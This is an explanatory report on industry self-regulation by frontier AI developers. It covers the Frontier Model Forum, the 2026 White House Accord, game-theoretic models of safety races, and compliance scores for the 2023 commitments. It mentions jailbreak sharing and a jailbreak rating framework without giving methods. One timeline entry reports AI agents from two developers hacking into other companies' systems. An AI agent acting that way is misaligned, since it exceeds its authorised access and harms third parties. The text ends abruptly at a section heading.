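# Industry self-regulation by frontier AI developers and whether governments can rely on it

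## What self-regulation means and which bodies the AI developers have formed

Industry self-regulation means that a group of firms, or their association, writes rules for the group and enforces them where possible. Stockbrokers, chemical makers and film studios have all practised some form of it, sometimes under a statute and sometimes to avoid one. Among the companies that build the most capable AI systems, it has so far consisted mostly of safety promises made to governments since 2023, both individually and jointly. The American government has relied on those promises. When six companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House on 29 September 2026, President Trump called for "tremendous self-regulation", as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

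Self-regulation covers four arrangements, which differ greatly in how far a government can rely on them. Under a company's own safety policy, the company writes the rules, decides whether it has kept them and, unless a law intervenes, can rewrite them when it likes. In a joint pledge, several companies sign the same text. This makes them easier to compare, but each is still responsible only for its own conduct, and nobody is assigned to check compliance. The September document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is a joint pledge. An industry association is an organisation with its own staff and budget, which firms in one industry form and fund to act for them jointly. It may do no more than publish guidance. A self-regulatory organization is an industry-funded body with power to make rules for its members and punish breaches, usually under a public agency. The Financial Industry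 Regulatory Authority, for example, regulates American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The AI developers have policies, pledges and an association. They do not yet have a self-regulatory organization, though the Accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly to write common standards.

A promise to a government is a credible commitment when the government has reason to believe it, either because breaking it would leave the company worse off than keeping it or because the company cannot easily break it. Even a sincere promise may not be credible. A promise to hold back a dangerous model is easy to keep when the developer has no such model, but harder when the model is finished, a rival is about to launch and revenue is waiting. The developer might still keep its word if breaking it would lead to a fine or a loss of customers, or if the release requires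 an outside party's approval. A fine or a loss of customers also depends on somebody finding out about the breach.

Joint promises have two problems of their own, free riding and adverse selection. Free riding means benefiting from others' restraint without exercising any. If five developers test slowly and carefully and the industry keeps its good reputation, a sixth that skips the testing benefits from that reputation too. Adverse selection, a term from the economics of insurance, here means that a scheme with weak checks tends to attract the firms that most need its good reputation and least deserve it. Both problems are arguments for a public backstop, a government power to step in, approve rules or punish if self-regulation fails.

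### The developers, and what governments want from them

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. That level changes over time, and lawmakers and the industry define it differently. Lawmakers use compute, meaning the chips, data centres and power that go into training and running a model. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) reports that European Union law flags models at 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), while California and New York set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. The developers' own association, the Frontier Model Forum, prefers a relative measure. Its *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been widely deployed for at least twelve months. A company nearly a year behind the leader can therefore qualify, which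 the Forum intends because it wants to include more companies than the current leaders.

The American developers at or near the frontier in late 2026 are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Their order can change with any release. In *AI #190*, thezvi covered new flagship models from Google and Meta in a single week that autumn and thought it too early to judge either. Microsoft and Amazon belong to the Forum, and the chip maker Nvidia signed the Accord. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek have joined neither.

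Governments want different things from these companies. The Trump administration wants assurance without legislation. Trump has argued for light-touch regulation, and the Accord carries no penalties and leaves open whether its steps should ever become law. The EU, California and New York have already legislated, so for them voluntary commitments can at most supplement the law where practice changes faster than statutes can. Security agencies and public testing bodies want early notice of dangerous capabilities. The Forum's executive director told a House subcommittee that many developers already have voluntary, one-to-one channels for this with the US government, including its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and described these channels as worth strengthening (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

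An association could meet the needs of one of these governments but not another. For example, early warning of a new hacking capability is very useful to a security agency, but a legislature can't judge from it whether dropping a bill is safe.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023. They were among seven AI companies that President Biden had met the week before to seek voluntary safeguards, according to AIwire's *Frontier Model Forum*. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Meserole listed the same six members in June 2026.

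Only four of the Forum's six members, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, also signed the Accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting without signing. The other two signatories, xAI and Nvidia, do not belong to the Forum. A government therefore has no single body through which it can deal with the American industry.

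The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, which covers trade associations and business leagues, and it has a policy against lobbying. Each member appoints one director. Four of the six directors listed in the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) hold policy or public-affairs posts at their companies. In its launch text, the Forum promised an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives", and in September 2024 it still described a global advisory board, with people from academia and civil society, as a future plan. Its current account of its governance mentions only the executive director and the members' representatives. If the Forum supervised its members, the people overseeing that work would be employees of those members.

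Member fees fund it, and it is small. Its first tax filing, available on the website Siviq, shows $2 million in dues and about $1 million in spending for the year to June 2024, with a fifth of the spending going to legal fees. The director had no staff until March 2024. Revenue reached $3 million in the 2025 fiscal year. Anthropic took in that much every half hour or less in the third quarter of 2026, based on thezvi's figure of $16.8 billion for its revenue. A budget of this size pays for meetings, reports and a secure channel for messages, but would not pay for inspectors at six highly complex engineering operations.

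The Forum has three mandates: to identify best practices and support the development of standards, to advance the science of AI safety and security, and to facilitate the sharing of information among government, academia, civil society and industry. (The launch statement, which Microsoft published, also spoke of supporting AI applications for problems such as climate change and cancer detection. That aim has gone from the list.)

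Under the first mandate, the Frontier Model Forum issued eighteen short briefs and five technical reports between October 2023 and July 2026, according to its *Publications*. They cover topics such as how to test a model for dangerous capabilities, how to use outside assessors, and when a model's knowledge of biology calls for stronger safeguards. Much of this material describes what members already do or are coming to agree on. Regulators can borrow from it, but members are not required to follow it.

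The Forum has pursued its second mandate mostly through grants. The AI Safety Fund, a $12 million pool from the four founding companies and several philanthropies, gave $4 million to twelve recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to eleven in November 2025. One grant helped produce the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measures whether a model can help someone troubleshoot laboratory work on viruses. Independent tests like this have some value to governments whatever happens to the Forum, because government testers can use them too.

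Information sharing matters most here, since it comes closest to something a government might rely on. In March 2025 the members signed an agreement that covers three kinds of information:

- flaws in models, including jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards;
- threats, meaning attempts to break into models or manipulate them;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological or chemical weapons, offensive hacking, or a model's ability to act on its own.

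The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) limits recipients' use of shared information to listed safety and security purposes, such as evaluations, better safeguards and incident response plans. In February 2026 the Forum reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and that this had helped firms improve their systems. The claim may well be true, but outsiders have only the Forum's word for it, because the Forum's *Progress Update* gives no count of the items exchanged and identifies no particular flaw that a member fixed.

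A harder problem for a government that hopes to learn of danger this way is that the 2025 agreement covers information sharing, not incident reporting. The Frontier Model Forum describes sharing as voluntary and continuous, whereas incident reporting means formally notifying a public authority after a defined event, generally because a law or order requires it. In May 2026 the agreement still ran among the six members, and the Forum was planning to "explore" what it might appropriately share with governments. The Forum also warned against making participation in a sharing forum trigger a duty to report, because companies would then "rationally limit what they share". This concern about candour is fair, but it also means that the channel works partly because the government is not in it.

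What officials know after three years isn't encouraging either. Meserole, the Forum's director, told Congress in June 2026 that policymakers' awareness of where AI hacking capabilities were heading had been "relatively low", although the trend had been visible for nearly two years. He offered this as a reason to strengthen existing channels, and officials could have followed the published test results themselves. Still, keeping governments informed is part of the Forum's third mandate.

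The Forum's newest product is a Jailbreak Rating Framework, released in November 2026. It is meant to give companies and security researchers one method for rating how dangerous a jailbreak is when it unlocks a model's hacking abilities, so that they can compare findings and fix the worst first. Version 1.0 is preliminary. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and does not yet know whether different assessors reach similar ratings. It advises against relying on the system in the meantime, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. Executives from five members praised the framework in the Frontier Model Forum's announcement, *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. No Meta executive appeared in it, and none of the five committed to using the framework.

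### What the Forum can require of a member

To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, according to the Forum's *Membership* page. It must publicly acknowledge that such models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It must also give evidence that it reviews the safety of its models throughout their life and supports safety research, including evaluations by third parties. Finally, it must commit to taking part in the Forum's activities and to at least three years of financial support.

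The Forum's condition on safety reviews requires a member to have processes that "may lead to the delay or suspension" of a model's deployment. The Forum does not specify what finding should cause a delay, or who outside the company should see the finding. A company could approve every model it reviewed for years and remain a member.

The Forum mentions no audits, fines or expulsions on the same page or in its account of its governance, and no procedure for reassessing a member whose record has worsened. Sharing information is voluntary even for companies that have signed the agreement, and the strictest rule in the arrangement limits what recipients may do with a rival's information. The Forum can ask for money, attendance and documents, and it can reject applicants, but neither page gives it power to make a member test a model, open its records or hold back a release.

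The Forum never offered to do these things. It calls itself an industry-supported non-profit for advancing safety and security, and its lack of coercive power may help with that work, since engineers from rival firms will probably talk more freely to a convenor than to a body that can punish their employers. The admission criteria also give companies some incentive to act, because a company must publish a safety policy before it can join. But xAI has remained outside the Forum and still signed an accord at the White House, so staying out does not prevent a developer from dealing with the government.

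### Chronology

The dates below follow the Forum and the White House's dealings with the developers.

- July 2023: President Biden meets seven AI companies to seek the voluntary safety commitments of that year.
- 26 July 2023: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launch the Frontier Model Forum.
- 25 October 2023: The founders announce the Forum's executive director.
- 8 February 2024: The Forum joins the US AI Safety Institute's consortium as a founding member.
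- 1 April 2024: The AI Safety Fund begins its first round of grants.
- 20 May 2024: Amazon and Meta join the Forum.
- 28 March 2025: The Forum announces its information-sharing agreement.
- 4 August 2025: The Forum publishes its technical report on third-party assessments.
- 16 February 2026: The Forum reports on the first year of information sharing.
- 4 June 2026: Meserole testifies to a House subcommittee on AI and cybersecurity.
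- Summer 2026: OpenAI and Anthropic disclose that their AI agents have hacked into other companies' systems.
- 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI sign the Accord.
- November 2026: The Forum releases version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework for comment.
- 3 December 2026: Administration officials meet the signatories, who agree to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

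What would a government need to see before relying on an association instead of a law? The question is easier to test with one promise in view. Suppose the members of an association have all agreed not to release a model until outside evaluators have checked whether it helps people to make biological weapons, and suppose one of them, under pressure from a rival's launch, releases a model without the check. The government would want to know:

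1. Is the rule exact enough that two outsiders would agree the company had broken it?
2. Would anybody other than the company find out, and would they find out before the release or months after?
3. What would the company lose, and is that more than it gained by launching early?
4. Would the other members really impose that loss on a firm that sits on their board and pays its share of the budget?
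5. If they would not, who in government could step in, and under what power?
6. Do developers outside the association follow the same rule, or has the association only held back its own members while the danger arrives from somewhere else?

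## When a firm gains by keeping a promise made jointly with its rivals

If one of six developers skips the agreed check for biological-weapons risks because a rival is about to launch, that developer gains some weeks of sales and attention. It also risks a penalty and losing whatever the agreement was worth to it. Simple algebra shows when these expected losses outweigh the gain.

### Keeping the rule

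Let g stand for what the company gains by one breach. Somebody catches it with probability q. It then pays a fine F at once and loses l in every later period, perhaps because customers leave or because its rivals stop sharing information with it. A loss next year matters less to the company than the same loss today, so it multiplies a loss one period away by a discount factor δ, which lies between 0 and 1, a loss two periods away by δ², and so on. Over an endless future the later losses add up to δl/(1 − δ). A company that cares only about profit keeps the rule if

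g ≤ q(F + δl/(1 − δ)).

If a company gains 10 by breaking the rule, loses 2 in every later period once caught, and has a discount factor of 0.9, the later losses are worth 18 today. When detection is certain, that loss exceeds the gain, so the company keeps the rule even without a fine. If it expects only half of breaches to be detected, the expected loss falls to 9, and the company gains by breaking the rule. A fine of 2 for detected breaches raises the expected loss to 10, matching the gain and just removing the incentive to cheat.

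| Situation | q | F | δ | Expected loss | Does the company give up a gain of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain detection | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 18 | Yes |
| Even odds of detection | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 9 | No |
| Even odds and a small fine | 0.5 | 2 | 0.9 | 10 | Just |
| Certain detection, but the contest may end | 1 | 0 | 0.81 | 8.5 | No |

Without any fine, an association would have to catch about 56% of breaches (10 divided by 18) to hold this company to its word.

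The loss l is the hardest of these quantities to estimate because it depends on what the other members do. A company that expects the agreement to collapse next month anyway has nothing to lose by breaking it today. Whether a company keeps its promise may therefore depend on whether it trusts its rivals, even when the temptation to break it is the same.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, treat trust as central to the problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They consider two companies that can each either invest properly in safety (cooperate) or skimp on it (defect). A company's payoff is *a* if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it defects alone and *d* if both defect. If the company thinks its rival will cooperate with probability *p*, it should cooperate when *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* is greater than *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

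In a prisoner's dilemma, c is larger than a and d is larger than b, so a company does better by defecting whatever its rival does, however much it trusts the rival. Repeated dealings can change that. In the example with certain detection, cheating on a cooperative rival leaves the company 8 worse off in the long run, so it will cooperate if it is confident enough that the rival will too. Askell and colleagues point out that trust and distrust both reinforce themselves, since a company that visibly trusts its rival less gives the rival a reason to trust it less.

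They also considered why drug companies don't generally cut back on safety to beat each other to market, even though they gain a great deal by being first. Their most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability, customers and self-regulation already make an unsafe drug expensive for its maker. Most of that pressure comes from outside the industry.

### A contest that someone may soon win

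In the calculation so far, the companies compete forever. Suppose instead that each period there is a 10% chance that the competition ends because one company builds a system so far ahead that its rivals no longer matter. A loss in the next period now counts only if the competition continues, so the discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. The later losses from breaking the rule shrink from 18 to about 8.5, and the company breaks it even if it is certain to be found out. The same is true whenever the chance that the competition ends is above about 7.4% per period.

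This happens because l lies entirely in the future. Once the race is over, the winner no longer needs its rivals' information or good opinion, and a loser has little left for them to take away. A company pays a fine immediately, so a fine of 1.5 would restore the rule if detection were certain. As a race nears its end, an association therefore has to rely less on lost goodwill and more on immediate penalties, but the Frontier Model Forum lists none in its rules. The temptation probably also grows, because the release that breaks the promise may be the one that wins the race.

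It is far from settled that AI development is a contest of this kind. Askell and colleagues accepted that very rapid progress could make it more like a game that companies play only once, with less reason to cooperate. But they called the case for a definite finishing line speculative, and thought that companies might instead race perpetually to stay ahead of each other. Whether companies keep the promise depends on which of these they believe. If an executive thinks that a decisive system is two years away, threats about the company's standing in year five won't persuade him to keep the promise, even if he is wrong about the date.

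### Joining in the first place

A company can also avoid the calculation by never making the promise. Suppose complying with the joint rule costs each of the six companies 3, and the government will pass a law if fewer than four comply. The law would cost every company 5, including any that had complied voluntarily.

| Number of other companies that comply | Cost of complying | Cost of staying out |
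|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | 8 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 or 5 | 3 | 0 |

If three companies already comply, a fourth company's decision determines whether the law comes. It pays 3 if it complies and 5 if it doesn't, so it complies. Each of the four members faces this same choice. The other two companies free ride, avoiding the law without paying anything. If five companies complied, any one of them could leave and save 3 without triggering the law, so the coalition doesn't grow beyond four.

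The four companies that comply each save 2 compared with what the law would cost them, and the two that don't each save 5. Every company would therefore rather be one of the two, and all six may hold out in the hope that others will comply first. No company has a reason to start, because a company complying alone would pay 8. A government that wants the coalition of four may have to help the companies form it.

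The coalition also depends on what the companies expect the government to do. If they put the chance of the law at 80% once the fourth member leaves, leaving costs that member 4 on average, compared with 3 for staying, so it still stays. If they put the chance below 60%, leaving costs less than 3 on average and the fourth company leaves. The other three then gain nothing by complying, so they leave too. The 60% figure assumes that compliance by all four companies rules the law out completely. If there were a 30% chance of a law even then, staying would cost 4.5 on average, and the chance after a departure would have to reach 90% to keep the fourth company in. In both cases, the fourth company stays only if its departure would raise the chance of a law by at least 60 percentage points.

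Mancur Olson argued in his classic *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people who share an interest often fail to act on it because each of them benefits whether or not he contributes. Thomas Schelling, in *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* (1978), looked for the smallest group that would gain by cooperating even if everyone else went on as before. In his example, that group has four members. Dawson and Segerson modeled a similar case for pollution in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (2008). In their model, a government threatens an emissions tax if an industry as a whole misses its target, and an agreement can survive even if only some firms cut emissions and the rest free ride.

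A coalition that leaves out some firms is tolerable for pollution, because a tonne that one factory saves makes up for a tonne that another emits. It is much less tolerable for AI models that could help someone make a biological weapon, because four careful developers can't make up for a fifth that releases such a model untested. A coalition large enough to hold off a law could therefore still be too small to prevent the harm.

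### The shared reputation

Even companies outside the scheme have a stake in how the others behave, because the public tends to judge an industry as a whole. Barnett and King (2008) found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one American chemical company hurt the share prices of others. The effect grew after the 1984 gas disaster in Bhopal, India, and shrank after the industry set up its own safety programme, Responsible Care. Share prices reflect what investors expect, so the result doesn't establish that the plants became safer.

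Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects a similar problem in AI if the industry has an accident like the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant. Suppose a rushed release earns its developer 10 but causes an accident, and each of the six companies, including the developer, loses 3 through damage to its reputation. The developer still gains 7, even though the six companies together lose 8.

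The five bystanders lose 15 between them, which gives them a good reason to police the sixth. But policing costs money and makes enemies, and each bystander would prefer that another did it. So even the companies that keep the rule free ride, by leaving its enforcement to others.

### Races in which companies can promise to be safe

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) builds enforcement into a model of an AI race. Companies meet in pairs and race for about a hundred rounds. In each round, a company can take safety precautions, which cost money, or skip them and move 50% faster. The first to finish wins a large prize, but a company that skipped precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything. Companies tend to copy whichever strategy has earned the most.

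With those speeds, the outcome depends on the risk of disaster. If the risk is above about 78%, careful behaviour spreads unaided. If it is below about 33%, recklessness spreads, and it also earns the companies more in total. In between, the companies would all do better if they were careful, but recklessness still tends to spread. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) describes the same three zones and concludes that the middle one needs some outside intervention.

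Han and colleagues then let the two companies promise each other, before the race, to take precautions. The other company or an outside institution can slow down a company that breaks the promise, but not one that never promised. When punishment reduced the punisher's speed by 0.3 units and the cheat's by a full unit, companies that promised, complied and punished cheats came to dominate much of the middle zone. When punishment slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some companies promised, cheated and survived.

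The paper's result about weak punishment applies fairly well to a real industry association, but its case for letting companies opt out does not. Its measure of social welfare adds up only the companies' own payoffs, and in its model a disaster hurts only the company that took the risk. Under those assumptions, a one-in-three chance of disaster can be worth taking for the sake of speed. If the victims are outsiders, as they would be in an epidemic, the range of conditions under which recklessness benefits everyone shrinks or disappears.

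Pairs are also easier to police than a group of six. In the model, companies that punish cheats are also reckless towards any partner that refuses to promise, so a company loses by refusing. A developer that sells one product to the whole world can't single out a company in this way, because its decision to test a model before release or skip the tests applies to everyone. To punish one company, it has to withhold something else. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, describes several possibilities, including joint safety tests, warnings about incidents and shared computing power for safety work, and argues that such collaboration gives each developer a stake in the others' commitment. This raises l in the formula, provided that the members would cut off a cheat.

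Customers could do some of the punishing instead. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes a probability that customers find out a company is reckless and refuse its product, so that it gains nothing from that round. This probability plays much the same role as q. Customers can punish recklessness only if they can tell a safe system from an unsafe one, and Askell and colleagues doubted that they could, since even specialists struggle to explain what a neural network does.

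People in an experiment didn't behave quite as the models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people recruited online played as companies in a two-sided race. Unsafe development moved them 1.5 steps per round instead of 1 and paid more immediately, but it raised the chance that a winner would lose everything, up to 10%, 60% or 90%. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

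Both of the researchers' preregistered hypotheses failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose unsafe development about as often as those facing 60%, and players' general appetite for risk didn't predict their choices. In a later exploratory analysis, the opponent's last move was the best predictor. When a player was level in the race and had just played safe, an unsafe move by the opponent nearly doubled the odds of an unsafe reply. The paper takes its title from falling behind, but the evidence for that effect is weaker. Race position had a statistically significant effect in one version of the full analysis but not in another.

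Players saw every move their opponent made, so detection was perfect, yet they still often chose the unsafe option. But they had made no promise, so they faced no penalty for breaking one. If companies react to each other in the same way, the threat of retaliation against a company that cheats is credible, which helps keep a promise in force. However, one breach, or perhaps even a false rumour of one, would also quickly lead other companies to break the promise.

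*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) extended the game to as many as five players, with language models as the players. Unsafe play didn't rise or fall steadily with the number of players, and the models differed widely. Some could recite the rules but couldn't keep track of the race or calculate their expected payoffs, so the results are weak evidence of how companies would behave.

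### When a disaster would ruin every company

In these races the reckless company bears the risk alone. But some leaders of AI companies fear a disaster that would also ruin their rivals, and in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow frontier development so that safety work could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them.

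In the model, two companies each choose how fast to develop at every moment, from a pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed speed below that maximum. There is no danger while the leading company's capability stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits for good, and the risk can rise as the leader pulls further ahead of safety research. Racing means developing at full speed, and pacing means keeping level with safety research.

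The outcome depends on how the risk of disaster compares with the profit from racing. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, safety research moves at half of full speed, a company's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1. If the risk of disaster from racing is equivalent to a constant rate below 0.5 per unit of time, restraint can't last, because each company would do better by racing whatever the other did. If the rate is above 1, the companies can't both keep racing, because one would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. Between 0.5 and 1, either racing or restraint can last.

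At a rate of 0.9, two evenly matched companies earn 0.40 per unit of their starting profit if they pace forever and 0.345 if they race, so both would rather pace. But a company slightly ahead that slows down while its rival races earns only 0.340, so it won't slow down first. An association is most useful in this range, where the companies want the same outcome and each mainly needs assurance that the other will pace too. At lower levels of risk, a joint promise fails unless an outside party adds a penalty.

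Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If safety research moves at nine-tenths of full speed, the two cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2, because a company then gains little by racing. Patience also helps, as it did in the simple formula.

The possibility that the contest ends has opposite effects in the two calculations. The 10% chance that someone wins weakened the promise because it was the same whatever the company did, whereas the risk of disaster in Fudenberg and Koh's calculation strengthens restraint because racing increases it. The simple formula can include this added risk. If a breach adds a probability x of destroying a future that the company values at V, the expected loss rises by xV. In the earlier case, where the contest might end and the expected loss had fallen to 8.5, a company that valued its future at 100 would keep the rule again if it thought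 the breach carried a 1.5% risk of ruin.

Pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide their newest models until they deploy them, a case Fudenberg and Koh also considered. If a company speeds up in secret, it builds a lead before its rival can respond and keeps that lead afterwards. In the middle range of risk, pacing then lasts only if the delay between building a model and revealing it is short enough. They suggest that embedded evaluators (independent testers with lasting, employee-like access to a developer's systems) could shorten the delay. A company might therefore gain by letting inspectors in, as long as its rival does the same.

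### Unequal companies and uncertain danger

Real companies don't know x, the risk of ruin, and they disagree about it. A company whose leaders put it at 5% has a strong reason to hold back, while one whose leaders put it at 0.1% has almost none, and a joint promise has to bind both. If each of six companies independently had a 10% chance of badly underestimating the risk, there would be a 47% chance that at least one did. Trout expects overconfidence to be common in a young industry with many venture-backed firms.

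This disagreement also affects what kind of game the companies are playing. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, disputes the usual view and invites readers to supply their own estimates of the chance of catastrophe. If racing is likely enough to destroy the company that does it, holding back is best even when the rival races, so the companies are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma.

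Companies that fear the danger don't always hold back, however. Askell and colleagues noted that a company might release a system it thought worse than none if it thought a rival's would be worse still. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that beyond a critical market size, companies race to build artificial general intelligence even though they expect achieving it to leave them worse off. Commitment devices help in only some of the settings they study.

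Askell and colleagues, however, regarded the purely profit-seeking company as a kind of worst case, because the people who run and staff these firms usually care whether their products hurt anyone. Fudenberg and Koh likewise expect more restraint from companies that consider harm to society as well as to themselves. But a government can't easily tell whether a company's leader sincerely cares about such harm or has only learned to talk that way, and even a sincere leader may be gone in a year.

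The six companies in the joining example were also identical, but real companies differ. A law that costs one developer 5 might cost another only 2, because the second already does most of what the law would require. The second developer would rather have the law than pay 3 to prevent it, so the threat of the law wouldn't keep it in the coalition. If four of the six companies were in that position, only two would have any reason to comply, and the scheme would never start.

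Differences in progress cause even more trouble for a pacing agreement, in which rivals promise to slow down together. In Fudenberg and Koh's version, the leader waits while the trailing company keeps racing until it catches up. If safety research is too far behind, the leader prefers to keep racing and accept the risk. Even when it agrees to wait, it has to give up the lead its investors paid for.

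## What the developers promised and what they kept

A penalty deters a company from breaking a promise only if others can tell when it has done so, and that depends a good deal on how the promise is worded. American developers have signed three main joint texts on safety: the White House commitments of July 2023, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and the Accord of September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed all three. Nvidia did not sign in Seoul, and xAI did not sign in 2023.

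### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies made eight commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023. Eight more companies made them that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included red-teaming their models (attacking them to find out what harm they can do) and sharing information about dangers with each other and governments. The companies also promised to protect their model weights, the trained parameters that a thief could use to run a model, and to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do.

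Excerpts in Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, show that parts of the three-page text are fairly exact. The companies promised that their red-teaming would draw on independent experts for every major public release within the commitments' scope, and would give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks. If a developer released a covered model without any outside check on whether it could help with biological weapons, two observers would probably agree that the developer had broken this promise. They would be less likely to agree about a developer that had hired one biologist for one afternoon, because the text doesn't specify how much testing is enough or what results should stop a release.

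The scope also had a gap. The July version covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, so it didn't cover a model that matched the leading one without surpassing it. When the second group signed in September, the White House changed the test to models more powerful than the company's own best, which closed most of the gap. A smaller model that was unusually good at biology could still be excluded, because the test compared overall power.

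The companies intended to keep these commitments until laws on the same subjects came into force. The White House set up no mechanism for monitoring them, and Biden left office eighteen months later. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked all sixteen signatories whether they would keep their pledges. Its article, *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*, reports that only some explicitly said they would, and that Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody undid the companies' commitments. They still stand in a sense, though a company could stop following them without telling anyone.

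### How sixteen companies scored

Wang and colleagues, from Brown, Harvard and Stanford, examined whether the companies had kept these promises. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the original text, and applied them to all sixteen companies. For example, to get the point for empowering its trust and safety team, a company had to identify such a team and document that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. The researchers counted only documents that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

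Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363, or 76%, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. Much of the disagreement came from ambiguous wording in the commitments, so a company and a regulator would probably disagree about many of the same points.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Microsoft scored 73% and Amazon 67%. The table shows the results for the five companies that later signed the Accord.

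| Commitment | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Nvidia | OpenAI | Average of all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 100% | 67% | 67% | 67% | 100% | 35% |
| Information sharing | 100% | 75% | 75% | 25% | 100% | 53% |
| Security of model weights | 67% | 33% | 0% | 0% | 67% | 23% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% | 34% |
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
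| Public reporting | 100% | 86% | 71% | 86% | 71% | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 50% | 100% | 75% | 25% | 75% | 55% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 0% | 67% | 67% | 33% | 67% | 35% |
| All 30 indicators | 80% | 77% | 67% | 50% | 83% | 53% |

An average of 53% doesn't mean that the companies broke half their promises. A zero means that the researchers found no sufficient public evidence, and the companies had promised to publish their conduct only under the commitment on public reporting. Some had good reasons for silence, since a detailed account of how a company guards its model weights would help a thief. But for every indicator on weight security, at least one company had published enough to get the point, so the others could probably have disclosed more than they did. (The paper's abstract gives the average for weight security as 17%, not 23%. The gap is exactly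 what one company, Palantir, contributes if it gets full marks instead of none.)

The scores also overstate how well some companies kept their promises. Half of the sixteen companies made no models that produce audio or images, and most of these automatically passed the indicators on marking such content. Wang and colleagues also gave companies credit for a helpful step even when they did something else that worked against it. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

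The worst result for a government is that only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the authorities, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly. They were also the only companies that could show that their red-teaming covered all the dangers on the 2023 list.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places in the study, with an average score of 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. This is weak evidence that joining an industry association makes a company behave better. The Forum admits only companies that publish guidelines for evaluating their models, and companies got credit in the study for publishing, so members would have scored well even if membership had changed nothing.

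Early signatories also did better, with the July 2023 group averaging 69% and the September group 45%. But six of the seven companies in the July group are the Forum's members, so this comparison largely repeats the one by Forum membership. The seventh, Inflection, never joined the Forum and scored 37%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments better fitted the first group's existing business practices.

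Several companies also published accounts of their own compliance, and the researchers disagreed with some of them. Meta counted its public releases about its models as information sharing, but the researchers counted only sharing that went beyond publicly available information. Salesforce took credit for paying outsiders to report flaws but did not specify that the program covered its AI systems. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence needed to show it has been met, fit each company's role, and be followed by public reports, perhaps six months after signing.

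### The Seoul commitments

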